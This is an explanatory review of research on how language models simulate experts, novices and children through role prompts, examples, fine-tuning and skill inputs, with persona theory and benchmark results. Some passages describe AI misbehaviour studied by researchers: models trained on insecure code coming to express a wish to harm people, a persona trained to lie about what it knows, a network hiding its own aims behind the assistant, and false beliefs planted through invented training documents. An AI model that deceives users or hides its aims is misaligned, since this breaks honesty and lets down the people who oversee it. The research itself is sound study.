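# How Well Language Models Simulate Experts and Novices

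## Personas, expertise levels and how a prompt sets them

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Users of a chat product based on one can tell it to answer as a physicist, a layperson, a struggling pupil or a six-year-old. This instruction is a role prompt, and the character expressed in the resulting text, including its traits, knowledge and manner, is a persona. An expert persona has high knowledge or skill in some field. A low-ability persona, such as a beginner or a child, has less knowledge or skill than the model can show. The fidelity of a simulation is how closely the persona's answers, errors and reasoning match those of the real person or group the prompt describes.

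People simulate expertise for different reasons. Some prompt writers want better answers, and *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives "Act as if you were a world-class programmer" as a typical instruction. Others want several kinds of expertise at once. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a system, PersonaFlow, that brings simulated specialists, such as a chemist and a political scientist, into one brainstorming session. Teacher trainers want simulated pupils who do not understand the material. In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue that such pupils let new teachers practise without risk to real children. A review by Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla (2025), *Simulating Students with Large Language Models*, adds that simulated students can be used to try out curricula and assessments. Test designers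 need to know how hard a question is before they put it in an exam. Pilot studies with real pupils can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars, so Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried a simulated classroom instead in *Take Out Your Calculators*. Survey researchers simulate respondents. *The AI interviewer* describes a project that simulated more than 1,000 real people, each from an interview with that person. The simulations matched people's answers to the US General Social Survey almost as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later.

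How realistic a persona needs to be depends on its use. Someone who prompts a model to answer as a physicist may be satisfied with a correct answer even if the persona is unconvincing. A test designer simulating pupils needs the model to give wrong answers to the questions that real pupils get wrong.

### From text prediction to a default assistant

Developers make a chat model in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, they run billions or trillions of text examples through the network, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At each point in the text, the network predicts what comes next, and the training procedure adjusts its weights (the strengths of the connections between its units) to make the real continuation more probable. This stage produces a base model.

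Predicting text well requires more than knowing grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that a network has to multiply to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, and has to model the participants, including their goals and writing styles, to continue a web forum discussion. A forum page may contain a beginner's muddled question and a specialist's reply, and the network has to predict both. But a base model has no settled character of its own. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes such models as unpredictable and prone to drift between voices and personalities.

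The second stage, post-training, produces the default assistant, the helpful character that a chat model plays when nobody gives it another role. Developers train the model further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, partly by showing it good replies (supervised fine-tuning) and partly by rewarding replies that they prefer or that score well on their tests (reinforcement learning). Even a base model can produce a rough version of this character if its input looks like a transcript in which an assistant has been helpful. Marks and colleagues mention an early prompt made of fourteen such conversations. They treat the assistant as one of many personas that pre-training makes available. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tested this view by comparing the assistant with 275 other roles.

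Post-training also makes it harder to simulate a novice, because it rewards accurate, helpful replies and a realistic beginner's replies are often neither. The table uses invented answers to show what a user might hope to get from three role prompts when asking why summer is warmer than winter.

| Role prompt | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| You are a climate scientist. | The Earth's axis leans by about 23.4 degrees. In summer your hemisphere tips toward the Sun, so the light arrives more steeply and the days last longer. Distance is not the reason: the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January. |
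| You are an adult with no scientific training. | I think the Earth gets nearer to the Sun in summer, doesn't it? So everything heats up. |
| You are a five-year-old. | Because the sun stays up late and we go to the beach! |

Suppose the five-year-old had said, "Because the Earth leans over, silly!" The voice would still be a child's, but few children of that age could give that explanation. This is an example of leakage, which happens when a role's words or actions show knowledge or skill that the role should lack.

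Answering as a novice also differs from writing for one. A request to explain the seasons to a five-year-old calls for a true answer in simple words. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) covers writing for readers at different levels. In that paper, novices need short replies that explain the basics without jargon, and experts want dense replies that put the conclusion first.

### The levels that researchers have asked for

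The least specific descriptions name an occupation or a field. *Principled Personas* (2025) narrows the field in steps. For a question about what elephants think of humans, the prompt casts the model as an expert in biology, then in zoology, then in elephants. Other descriptions give experience instead of a job. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) contrasts statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with "I'm just starting to learn about this topic", but these statements describe the user, not the model's role.

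Educational researchers describe levels in finer detail. An, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response*, wrote five student profiles for algebra, from near-expert to a "struggling student who has low mastery of most algebra concepts". *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025) covers 11 models playing American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. Acquaye and colleagues combined the same three grades with the four attainment levels of the US national school assessment, and made each simulated classroom 25% Below Basic, 35% Basic, 25% Proficient and 15% Advanced. Researchers also set levels for workplace skills. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), simulated test-takers have a level from 1 to 4 in conflict resolution or project management, and the researchers check whether their assessment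 recovers the assigned level.

Age is another scale. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (2024), Milička, Marklová and colleagues simulated children aged one to six in 1,296 trials. For foreign languages, researchers use the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which runs from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most proficient. *Towards Ontology-Based Descriptions of Conversations with Qualitatively-Defined Concepts* (2025) notes that the framework defines its levels in words, often subjectively. For example, a B1 speaker "can produce simple connected texts".

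Chess measures skill numerically with the Elo rating, which rises when a player wins and falls when they lose. *Chessformer* (2026), which introduces the chess model Maia-3, gives a range from roughly 500 for weak players to 3,000 for the strongest humans.

A role can also limit knowledge by date without limiting ability. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras as roles. The simulated Darwin, speaking in 1882, denies any knowledge of DNA.

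Researchers can compare a simulation with real people only when the prompt names a group whose performance has been recorded. Eighth-graders have published success rates on each test question, and players rated 1,500 have left records of their games. No such data exist for "an expert in elephants", so researchers can only test whether that prompt improves the model's answers.

### Ways to set a level

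The simplest method is a role prompt alone. Developers often put it in the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. It can be a single sentence or a detailed description. Sturgeon and colleagues, for example, specified each character's identity, era, style of speech and limits of knowledge. *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (2025) uses a prompt that instructs a tutor to keep its grammar and vocabulary at the learner's level and lists what a learner at that level should be able to do. *UniMaia* (2026) puts a chess rating into an ordinary sentence about an anonymous player. Milička and colleagues tried a less direct version, in which the model first explained child psychology as an expert and then used that explanation to continue a child's side of a conversation.

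A second method puts examples into the context, the text the model processes before it answers. Milička and colleagues opened some trials with about 100 lines of real conversation between a child and an adult, without stating the child's age. Sturgeon and colleagues used up to 32 questions and answers about a person's life without naming the person.

Kogan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retcon*, measured how much examples help a model match a requested language level. They told a Gemini model to act as an English instructor and reply at a given CEFR level, and a separate model scored the difficulty of each reply. With one CEFR step counted as 1, the instruction alone gave a mean squared error of 1.62, a typical miss of about one and a quarter levels. Adding example conversations cut the error to 0.66 at best. Their own technique, also called Retcon, cut it to 0.54 by stating the measured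 level of earlier turns throughout the conversation, so that each of those turns serves as an example. The scoring model's own error was up to 0.4, so part of the remaining error may be noise. The experiment used one older model and measured only the difficulty of a tutor's language, not whether a model can believably simulate a learner.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 300 in-character answers for each persona. With the role prompt alone, the model already answered every question about its identity in character, but its replies to open-ended questions scored only 59 out of 100 for staying in character. Fine-tuning raised that score to 87. *Controlling Language Difficulty in Dialogues with Linguistic Features* (2025) reports a similar gain for language levels. Prompts with examples produced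 markedly worse dialogue at C2, while small fine-tuned models held the level about as well and kept up the quality of the conversation.

Some specialised models have an explicit skill input, a setting for skill that is separate from the rest of the input. Maia-2, the chess model that Jiao and colleagues studied, takes the board together with one of 11 rating bands. Its successor Maia-3 accepts any rating *k*. Training gives it two lists of 128 numbers, *e*_weak for a rating of 0 and *e*_strong for a rating of 5,000, and the model mixes them:

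*e*_k = γ · *e*_weak + (1 − γ) · *e*_strong, where γ = (5000 − *k*) / 5000

For a rating of 1,200, γ is 0.76, so the input is 76% weak and 24% strong. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes changing the rating as moving along a single straight line. A researcher can hold the board and the weights fixed and change only the rating, which is a cleaner experiment than rewording a prompt. However, the method requires training data with a skill label on every example, which ordinary text doesn't have.

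A separate program, rather than the language model, can also decide whether a simulated student answers correctly. An and colleagues broke an algebra course into 864 small pieces of knowledge and gave each simulated student a probability of mastering each piece. For every question, a program uses these probabilities to decide at random whether the student has the pieces that the solution requires. The language model then writes an explanation to fit the outcome.

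### Style, correctness and knowledge

A role can change the style of a model's answers (vocabulary, sentence length, hesitation and confidence), their correctness (how many are right and which ones are wrong), and the knowledge the model draws on to produce them. One can change without the others, and much of the disagreement about whether models can "play dumb" comes from studies that measure different ones.

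An and colleagues found that a model can be given a student's role without scoring like that student. Three models answered 379 algebra questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, under all five student profiles. They scored between 96.8% and 100% under every profile, including the struggling student's. Milička and colleagues measured language and correctness in the same conversations, using tasks that test whether a child understands that another person can hold a false belief. The level of language and the correctness both rose with the simulated age, but GPT-4 was too accurate for the age in some conditions, notably when the prompt opened with transcripts of real children.

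A matching score does not show that a simulation is faithful either, because a simulated pupil could miss as many questions as a real one for reasons that no pupil has. Yuan and colleagues therefore require that a misconception show up on every problem where it applies, and that the pupil perform at the expected level everywhere else. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compares models' written reasoning, step by step, with what real learners said while they worked, and finds that it is fluent but lacks the fragments, doubts and errors of novice thinking. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) uses the term "competence leakage" for knowledge or reasoning outside the learner's assigned profile, and counts it as a failure even when the response is factually correct.

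Knowledge is the hardest of the three to judge from text. Jiao and colleagues give two possible explanations for a simulated novice's mistake. The novice setting may leave the model with less knowledge available, or the model may still have the knowledge but use it differently. Both explanations predict the same wrong answer. Yuan and colleagues argue from how models work, rather than from a measurement, that a model cannot "unknow" what it has learned. An expert persona can at most bring out knowledge that the default assistant leaves unused, because no prompt can supply a fact that is in neither the weights nor the context.

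### Tools for looking inside the network

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers examine activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes a text. Unlike the weights, which stay the same across prompts, activations change with every word. At each layer they form a long list (1,024 numbers in Maia-2), which one can picture as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers and returns a yes or a no. Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on 800 true and 800 false statements, then applied it to new statements while the model was in a role. Jiao and colleagues trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, whose presence on the board a program can determine exactly. High accuracy on new cases shows that the information is present and easy to read out, but not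 that the model uses it when choosing an answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, urge caution in drawing conclusions from presence alone. A probe may also track something other than its label. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that a truth probe might respond to how coherent a statement is, or how likely it is to appear in text. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the network could hold it in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick up.

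Steering vectors can test whether a model uses its internal representation of expertise. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* shows how to make one by subtracting the average activations for a set of novice statements from the average for a set of expert statements. The result is a direction in activation space. A researcher can measure how far a new text lies along it, or add it to the activations while the model writes and see whether the output changes. A predictable change is evidence that the direction affects the output, which a probe alone cannot provide. However, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the effect depends heavily on the layer, the strength, the prompts and the model, and a vector that improves one behaviour can damage coherence or accidentally activate a related feature.

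Both methods begin with a property the researcher picks in advance. A sparse autoencoder starts instead from the activations. This second network learns to rebuild each list of activations from a large stock of features, with only a few active at a time, and researchers then name each feature from the inputs that activate it. Marks and colleagues cite features for sarcasm and secrecy that activate on human writing with those traits and produce the same traits in the assistant when researchers inject the features. The names remain interpretations. Barez and colleagues list features that never activate, duplicates, and features that change when training is repeated from another random start.

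Jiao and colleagues strengthen the autoencoder features for a concept in their chess model, then check whether the weak player's move improves and whether probes can read the concept more easily than before. If the move improves but the probe reading doesn't change, the knowledge was already available to the weak player.

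## Why a text predictor imitates different levels of skill

A language model learns to predict text by both beginners and specialists, and the earlier words in a text give clues to which of them is writing. If an essay confuses mass with weight in its first paragraph, the rest probably contains more mistakes than a textbook chapter would. According to one widely discussed theory, a language model uses such clues, including any role prompt, to infer what kind of author is writing, and then continues as that author would.

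### From hidden authors to a selected persona

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tested this idea on an invented encyclopedia. Its A-type authors believed one set of propositions, its B-type authors believed another, and its O-type authors believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article had a single author, whose type was not stated in the text. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles and then had it generate new ones. Of the new articles, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author, and 36% fitted only an O-type author, so most were internally consistent even though they contradicted one another. A linear probe on the activations at the fifth token of an article identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting activations to the average for A-type articles, it generated A-type propositions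 89% of the time. The network had therefore learned to infer the author's type, and this inference affected the text it generated.

Andreas also gives an example from a version of GPT-3, in which a character named Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt describes Pat as a physicist, the model correctly predicts that both fall at the same rate. When the prompt says Pat "has never seen this demonstration before", the same model has Pat predict that the ball will land first, and then adds that Pat is wrong.

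In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus calls the network a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. A simulator can produce characters with any goals and any degree of skill, "bounded above but not below by the model's power", so a model can play a character less capable than itself but not one more capable. Pre-training rewards realistic text whether or not it is correct, and a realistic continuation of a beginner's essay contains a beginner's mistakes. For the same reason, janus warns that a model's answers to one prompt may understate what it could do with a better one.

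Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, added that the model does not settle on one character in advance. They compared it to an improvising performer and used the game of twenty questions as an example. A user asks a chat model to think of an object, questions it and then asks what the object was. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it never chose one at the start. Similarly, a model with the prompt "You are a beginner at algebra" starts with a range of possible beginners, and each sentence of the conversation narrows the range. Shanahan and colleagues were describing base models, and they considered it unclear how far this description holds after fine-tuning.

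Marks and colleagues extended the theory to fine-tuned models. In their persona selection model, each training example is evidence about the assistant's character, because some kinds of character would give that reply and others wouldn't. This explains why models trained to write insecure code may also begin to express a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly puts security holes into a user's program is more likely to be malicious. If the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, the same replies are no longer evidence of malice, and the broader change doesn't appear. By the same reasoning, many thousands of accurate replies are evidence that the assistant is knowledgeable.

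Marks and colleagues also point out that a character's mistake can have different causes. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake or may not know better. Similarly, some of a simulated novice's errors may be part of the role, and others may come from the limits of the network simulating the novice.

### The mixture formula

A short formula expresses the theory:

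p(text | context) = Σ p(author | context) × p(text | author, context)

The bar means "given", and the sum runs over all the authors who might be writing. The first factor is the weight on each author, which is how probable that author is given the text so far. The second is how probable the continuation would be if that author were writing it. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses a continuous version of the same formula, because real authors don't come in a few fixed types.

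Suppose there are only two authors, an expert who answers 90% of questions correctly and a novice who answers 30% correctly. If the context doesn't indicate which one is writing, each has a weight of 0.5, and the model scores 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. The table repeats the calculation for other weights. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Weight on the expert | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
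| No clue about the author | 0.50 | 60% |
| Expert label, before post-training | 0.90 | 84% |
| No label, after post-training | 0.98 | 88.8% |
| Expert label, after post-training | 0.99 | 89.4% |
| Novice label, after post-training | 0.70 | 72% |

The expert label adds 24 points before post-training but only 0.6 points afterward, because the post-trained model already answers almost entirely as the expert. This would explain why expert labels add little in most tests. No label can raise the score above 90%, the score of the best author in the mixture, because a label cannot add knowledge that the network lacks.

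A novice label can change the score much more, but it has to outweigh the evidence from post-training. At a weight of 0.98, the odds favour the expert by 49 to 1. To lower the weight to 0.7, the label has to cut those odds by a factor of 21, to about 2.3 to 1. If the odds had started even, an equally strong label would have lowered the score to about 33%, close to the novice's own 30%. The theory therefore predicts that the same novice prompt works better on a base model than on a chat model.

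A model that scored 72% would answer as the expert in some runs and as the novice in others, rather than like a pupil who knows 72% of the material. The second factor can also be inaccurate. If the network represents a novice as someone who gets 60% right, the score can't fall below 60% even when all the weight is on the novice.

Mistakes already in the text should also shift the weights. In the example, a novice is seven times as likely as an expert to get a question wrong, so each of the same author's wrong answers multiplies the odds that the author is a novice by seven. If the expert starts with a weight of 0.98, one mistake lowers the expected score on the next question from 88.8% to 82.5%, two lower it to 60%, and three lower it to 37.5%. Researchers can test this prediction by putting errors into a model's context.

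### Whether errors in the context make a model less skilled

Much of the early evidence comes from programming. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that Codex, a model fine-tuned on code, wrote more bugs after a prompt with subtle bugs than after a clean one, even when told to write correct code. The researchers doubted that the bugs had merely confused the model, because its training data contained plenty of poor code. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that the gap between buggy and clean prompts grew with model size, although larger models wrote more correct code overall. It attributes the growing gap to training data in which buggy code tends to precede more buggy code, a pattern that better predictors imitate more closely.

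Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reported a much larger effect in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*. They took the first part of a correct program, reversed one operator, such as a plus sign, and asked a model to write the rest. CodeGen-2B-mono produced a working program 54.9% of the time with the original beginning and 3.1% with the altered one, which was worse than the 9.3% it scored with no code to continue. Most of these failures do not seem to come from imitating a careless programmer, because a model that had inferred a less skilled author should have changed what it wrote. In 90% of the failures the researchers inspected, the model had not reacted to the altered operator. It wrote the kind of continuation it would have written after clean code, and the program failed because the planted error was still there.

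The errors in a later study probably came from memorised training data. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected real bugs that programmers had since fixed in open-source Java projects. They gave seven models the code before each faulty line and asked for the next line. GPT-4 wrote the correct line 12.27% of the time, compared with 29.85% for ordinary code. On average, 44.44% of the models' errors matched the historical bug exactly, as did 82.61% of GPT-4o's. The prompt stopped before the bug, so the models couldn't have used that error to judge the programmer's skill. The exact matches suggest that they had memorised the faulty lines.

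Memorisation is probably only part of the explanation. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) compares code models' output with the versions of each line that appeared in their training data. The models produced the buggy version more often than the fixed one regardless of which they had seen, but this tendency was stronger when they had seen only the buggy version.

Another explanation is that models copy patterns from the context regardless of who wrote them. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed solutions to a problem, told them to check each one and asked for a new solution. Accuracy typically fell by 10–20%. On one set of competition mathematics problems, a single failed solution lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, from 52% to 17.5%, while GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

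Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to study what the models were taking from the failed solutions. In this puzzle, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and a program can compare the structure of different attempts. Models shown a failed attempt produced new ones that resembled it more closely than attempts made from scratch did. Even when the researchers stated in the prompt that the earlier solution was wrong, the resemblance remained and accuracy on most tasks stayed well below normal. The author theory does not easily explain this result, because a solution labeled as wrong is weak evidence that the next author will be unskilled. But the model can still copy the solution's pattern.

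*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found signs of copying in longer conversations. Mistakes in the context lowered the performance of three commercial models by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding, and the models tended to repeat the wrong answer they had just seen. In tests on smaller models, the damage grew as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five, as both theories predict. However, a correct solution in the context also made models converge on it and explore fewer alternatives. A correct solution gives no reason to infer a less skilled author, so copying explains this finding better.

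*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar pattern over long tasks. The more errors the researchers planted in a model's record of its own earlier turns, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and this happened with larger models too. This result does not distinguish between the two explanations either.

Prompts that contain nothing useful to copy provide stronger evidence for author inference. Andreas describes an experiment on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. A model answered truthfully about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" who had thought carefully, and less than 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. Neither of the last two prompts gave any information about the test questions. The professor's title may not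 explain the improvement, because that prompt also included truthful sample answers and said the author wanted to tell the truth. But copying particular errors can't explain why false claims on other subjects made the answers worse. Models probably both copy from the prompt and infer what kind of author wrote it, and the buggy-code experiments are weaker evidence for author inference than they seem.

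### Base models as simulators of people who know less

If post-training concentrates the weight on one kind of author, a base model should imitate a variety of people better than a post-trained one, as Kang and colleagues argue. They call an ideal simulator of this kind a persona mixture model. They argue that in an instruction-tuned model, which is a base model trained further to follow requests, the author's personality no longer depends much on the context, so the model writes in much the same voice whoever it is supposed to be.

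Researchers compared seven base models with their tuned versions on continuing the human side of real conversations, including Reddit discussions and chats with AI systems. One of their measures, MAUVE, scores the overlap between two collections of text from 0 to 1. The larger base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 against real human replies on three sets of conversations, and the tuned versions scored substantially lower. The base models' replies to the same context were also more varied.

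In a travel-planning exercise, each simulated traveller had a private list of preferences, such as outdoor seating. When the other speaker opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?", the real person and the base model replied with a pleasantry, while the tuned model listed its requirements. Across the exercise, tuned models expressed three to seven times as many preferences per message as real people or base models did.

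The advantage of base models is less clear when the person being simulated knows little. Kang and colleagues write in their discussion that both kinds of model struggle to "unknow" what they have learned, and that base models reproduce common false beliefs and mistaken methods, but usually less often than real people do. Their experiments did not measure this. They measured style, variety and the order in which people raise things, so the results give more support for using a base model to simulate how a novice talks than to simulate what a novice gets wrong.

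Under the mixture formula, the shortage of errors could have two causes. The context may leave too much weight on knowledgeable authors, or the network's imitation of a less knowledgeable author may be too accurate. Kang and colleagues are exploring a remedy that could help with both. A second model would estimate how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact or method, and the base model could use that knowledge only that often. The rest of the time, the base model would have to answer again without it.

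### Whether anything stands behind the persona

The theory so far treats the network as a predictor with no aims of its own. Marks and colleagues call this the operating system view: the network runs the characters much as a computer runs programs, and any goals belong to the characters. The opposite extreme is the masked shoggoth, named after a monster from horror fiction, in which the network is an alien agent that plays the assistant for its own reasons and could stop. They place a router between these two extremes, a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to show. They also consider an actor, a human-like persona that plays another one.

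They use a hypothetical example to show how these pictures can produce identical behaviour. A network has learned to simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers then train it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a version of Alice who knows what happened and lies. Or it might give the same reply by switching to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case no character is lying.

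The evidence that Marks and colleagues review does not fit well with a model being either a pure text predictor or an agent with steady aims of its own. Claude Opus 4.6, given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, continued them as if they were part of a computer file. We would expect an agent with steady aims to show them there too. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin flip. Heads meant the assistant would get a probability problem, and tails meant it would get a request to help poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model was usually close to even. The assistant's preferences had affected the user's message, which would not happen if the model were only predicting coin flips.

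*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a more direct test on an open-weight chat model from Alibaba. It compares two hypotheses. Under the "predictor" hypothesis, the network predicts what the Qwen3 character would say, including any mistakes that character would make. Under the "just-persona" hypothesis, there is no predictor separate from the character, and the character pursues its values using all of the network's knowledge.

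The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 invented documents stating that Qwen3 holds a certain belief and that the belief is false. They then asked the model questions under system prompts that called it Qwen3, called it Claude or told it to role-play Qwen3. If the model is a predictor, it should repeat the false belief only when answering as Qwen3, but if it is just the persona, it should give the true answer under every name.

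The model repeated a harmless false belief about the biochemistry of lipoic acid more often as Qwen3 than as Claude, and most often when told to role-play Qwen3. As Qwen3, it was less likely to repeat a false belief about how a toxic compound forms, which could have hurt a user. When the researchers put the documents in the context instead of training the model on them, it attributed the belief to Qwen3 but did not adopt it.

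Another of their experiments is closer to simulating a person who knows less. They trained the model on facts from 2025 and on the statement that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. A faithful simulation of Qwen3 would have declined to answer questions about those facts. The model declined 5% of the time as Qwen3, 2% as Claude and 17% when told to role-play Qwen3. In most cases the character used knowledge that its description ruled out, which is a form of leakage.

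The researchers conclude that Qwen3-32B behaves somewhat like a predictor but is mostly well described as just the Qwen3 persona. They consider this a negative result because they had thought a much stronger predictor effect was plausible. They also acknowledge that the model may treat a name in the system prompt as an instruction to play a part, which would produce some of the same differences without a separate predictor.

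### Predictions for expert and novice prompts

These views lead to different expectations about role prompts. The table applies each of them to a prompt that names a level of expertise.

| View | Expert prompt | Novice prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Author inference in a base model | Raises accuracy when the author's skill was in doubt | Lowers accuracy and brings mistakes typical of novices |
| Persona selection after post-training | Adds little, because the assistant is already close to an expert | Lowers accuracy, but often by less than the description calls for |
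| Local copying | Changes little without good examples to copy | Changes little without mistakes to copy, and repeats the mistakes in any examples |
| Predictor or operating system | Gives the best answers the network can predict from an expert | Omits whatever the network predicts that the novice lacks, even if the resulting mistake could do harm |
| Just-persona | Adds no knowledge, because the assistant already uses all it has | The assistant acts the novice on request, leaks knowledge and avoids harmful mistakes more than harmless ones |
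| Masked shoggoth | Depends on aims that the role does not reveal | Depends on the same aims, so the network might hide knowledge or show it |

Repeated sampling can help separate some of these possibilities. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that a model that is making things up will give widely varying answers when a user regenerates its reply, while one playing a sincere but mistaken character will keep giving much the same answer. A novice persona with a settled misconception should therefore make the same mistake across runs. If expert and novice are still mixed, as in the 72% example, some runs should give the correct answer and others a mistaken one. A character that pretends not to know the answer might also be consistent, so Shanahan and colleagues propose checking for deception by asking the same question in different contexts. This check can help because a deceptive character has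 to fit its answers to what each listener already knows.

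## Tests of expert personas

Companies that sell language models often recommend expert roles. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from three of them. Google advises users to assign a role, Anthropic's documentation includes the template "You are an expert AI tax analyst", and OpenAI suggests "You are a world-class Python developer". The assumption is that a model told it is an expert will use more of its knowledge.

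Some researchers test expert personas with questions that have one right answer. Others ask for open-ended replies and have people or a second model grade them. Expert personas usually make little difference to the number of right answers and sometimes lower it, but graders often give replies written under the same personas higher marks for depth.

### The first comparisons between roles

In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) tested Vicuna-13B, an early open-weight chat model, on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They assigned each role with the phrase "If you were a", followed by the role's name. The model answered questions on high-school computer science, for example, as an expert in that subject, in another technical subject, and in an unrelated field such as the humanities.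 It scored highest when the persona's expertise matched the subject of the question, lower when the expertise was in a related subject, and lowest when it was in an unrelated field.

They also gave Vicuna a choice task in which a player picks ten times between two options with unknown average payoffs. A player can exploit the option that has paid better so far or explore the one they know less about. The researchers ran 2,000 games for each simulated age and each of six prompt wordings, and fitted this formula to the choices:

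P(option 1) = Φ(β₁ · V + β₂ · RU)

V is how much better option 1 looks based on the payoffs so far, RU is how much more uncertain its value is, and Φ converts the sum into a probability. A higher β₁ means more exploitation and a higher β₂ means more exploration. As the simulated age rose from 2 to 20, the model explored less, exploited more and earned more. Its earnings did not change significantly between 20 and 60. Psychologists have found a similar trend in real children, but Salewski and colleagues did not compare the model's choices with children's, so the result doesn't show that a simulated seven-year-old plays like a real one.

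Roles had a much larger effect on written descriptions. ChatGPT played different roles while describing 196 car models, and an image classifier then used only those descriptions to identify photographs of the cars. It identified about 4% of the cars from descriptions written as a two-year-old and 54.9% from those written as a 20-year-old.

None of this shows that an expert label helps. *Principled Personas* lists Salewski and colleagues' study among those that did not test the model without a role as a control. The study did include neutral roles, such as "student" and "average person", but these still gave the model a role. Matched experts may have scored higher than unmatched ones only because a role from the wrong field lowered the score.

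Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, added the control missing from the earlier study, which was to ask the question without a role. They tested 162 roles, including 112 occupations and various family and social relationships, on 2,410 MMLU questions. They used nine open-weight chat models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Mistral and FLAN-T5 families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. No role significantly improved accuracy, most had no detectable effect, and some lowered it. As in the earlier study, roles from the question's field did better than roles from other fields, but only by about 0.4 percentage points.

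Accuracy rose significantly when Zheng and colleagues used the answer key to pick the best of the 162 roles for each question. But when they trained classifiers to pick the role in advance, the choices were barely better than random, and for Qwen they were worse than random. The gain from using the answer key may be mostly hindsight. Five independent random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 76% of the time, so the best of 162 attempts will look good even if the roles only add noise.

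### The Wharton tests

Basil and colleagues at the Wharton School used harder questions and newer models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested the models on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with a doctorate in the relevant field get 65% of these right, and skilled non-experts with full access to the web get 34%. They also used 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a version of MMLU with ten options per question instead of four.

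A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the researchers collected 25 answers to every question under each prompt, for a total of 4,950 per prompt and model on GPQA and 7,500 on MMLU-Pro. They compared a baseline prompt with "world-class expert" roles in eight fields and with three low-ability personas. These were a layperson "with no special training in this subject", a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

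On GPQA, no expert role significantly improved any model's accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, expert roles did not significantly improve accuracy for five of the six models, and they significantly reduced it in nine cases. The table shows the main exceptions and the accuracy losses under low-ability personas.

| Test | Model | Role | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Young child | +9.8 points (interval 2.9 to 16.4) |
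| GPQA Diamond | o4-mini | Layperson, young child and toddler | Lower for all three |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o | Toddler | Significantly lower |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Engineering expert | +8.9 points (interval 3.3 to 14.8) |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Layperson and toddler | Lower for both |

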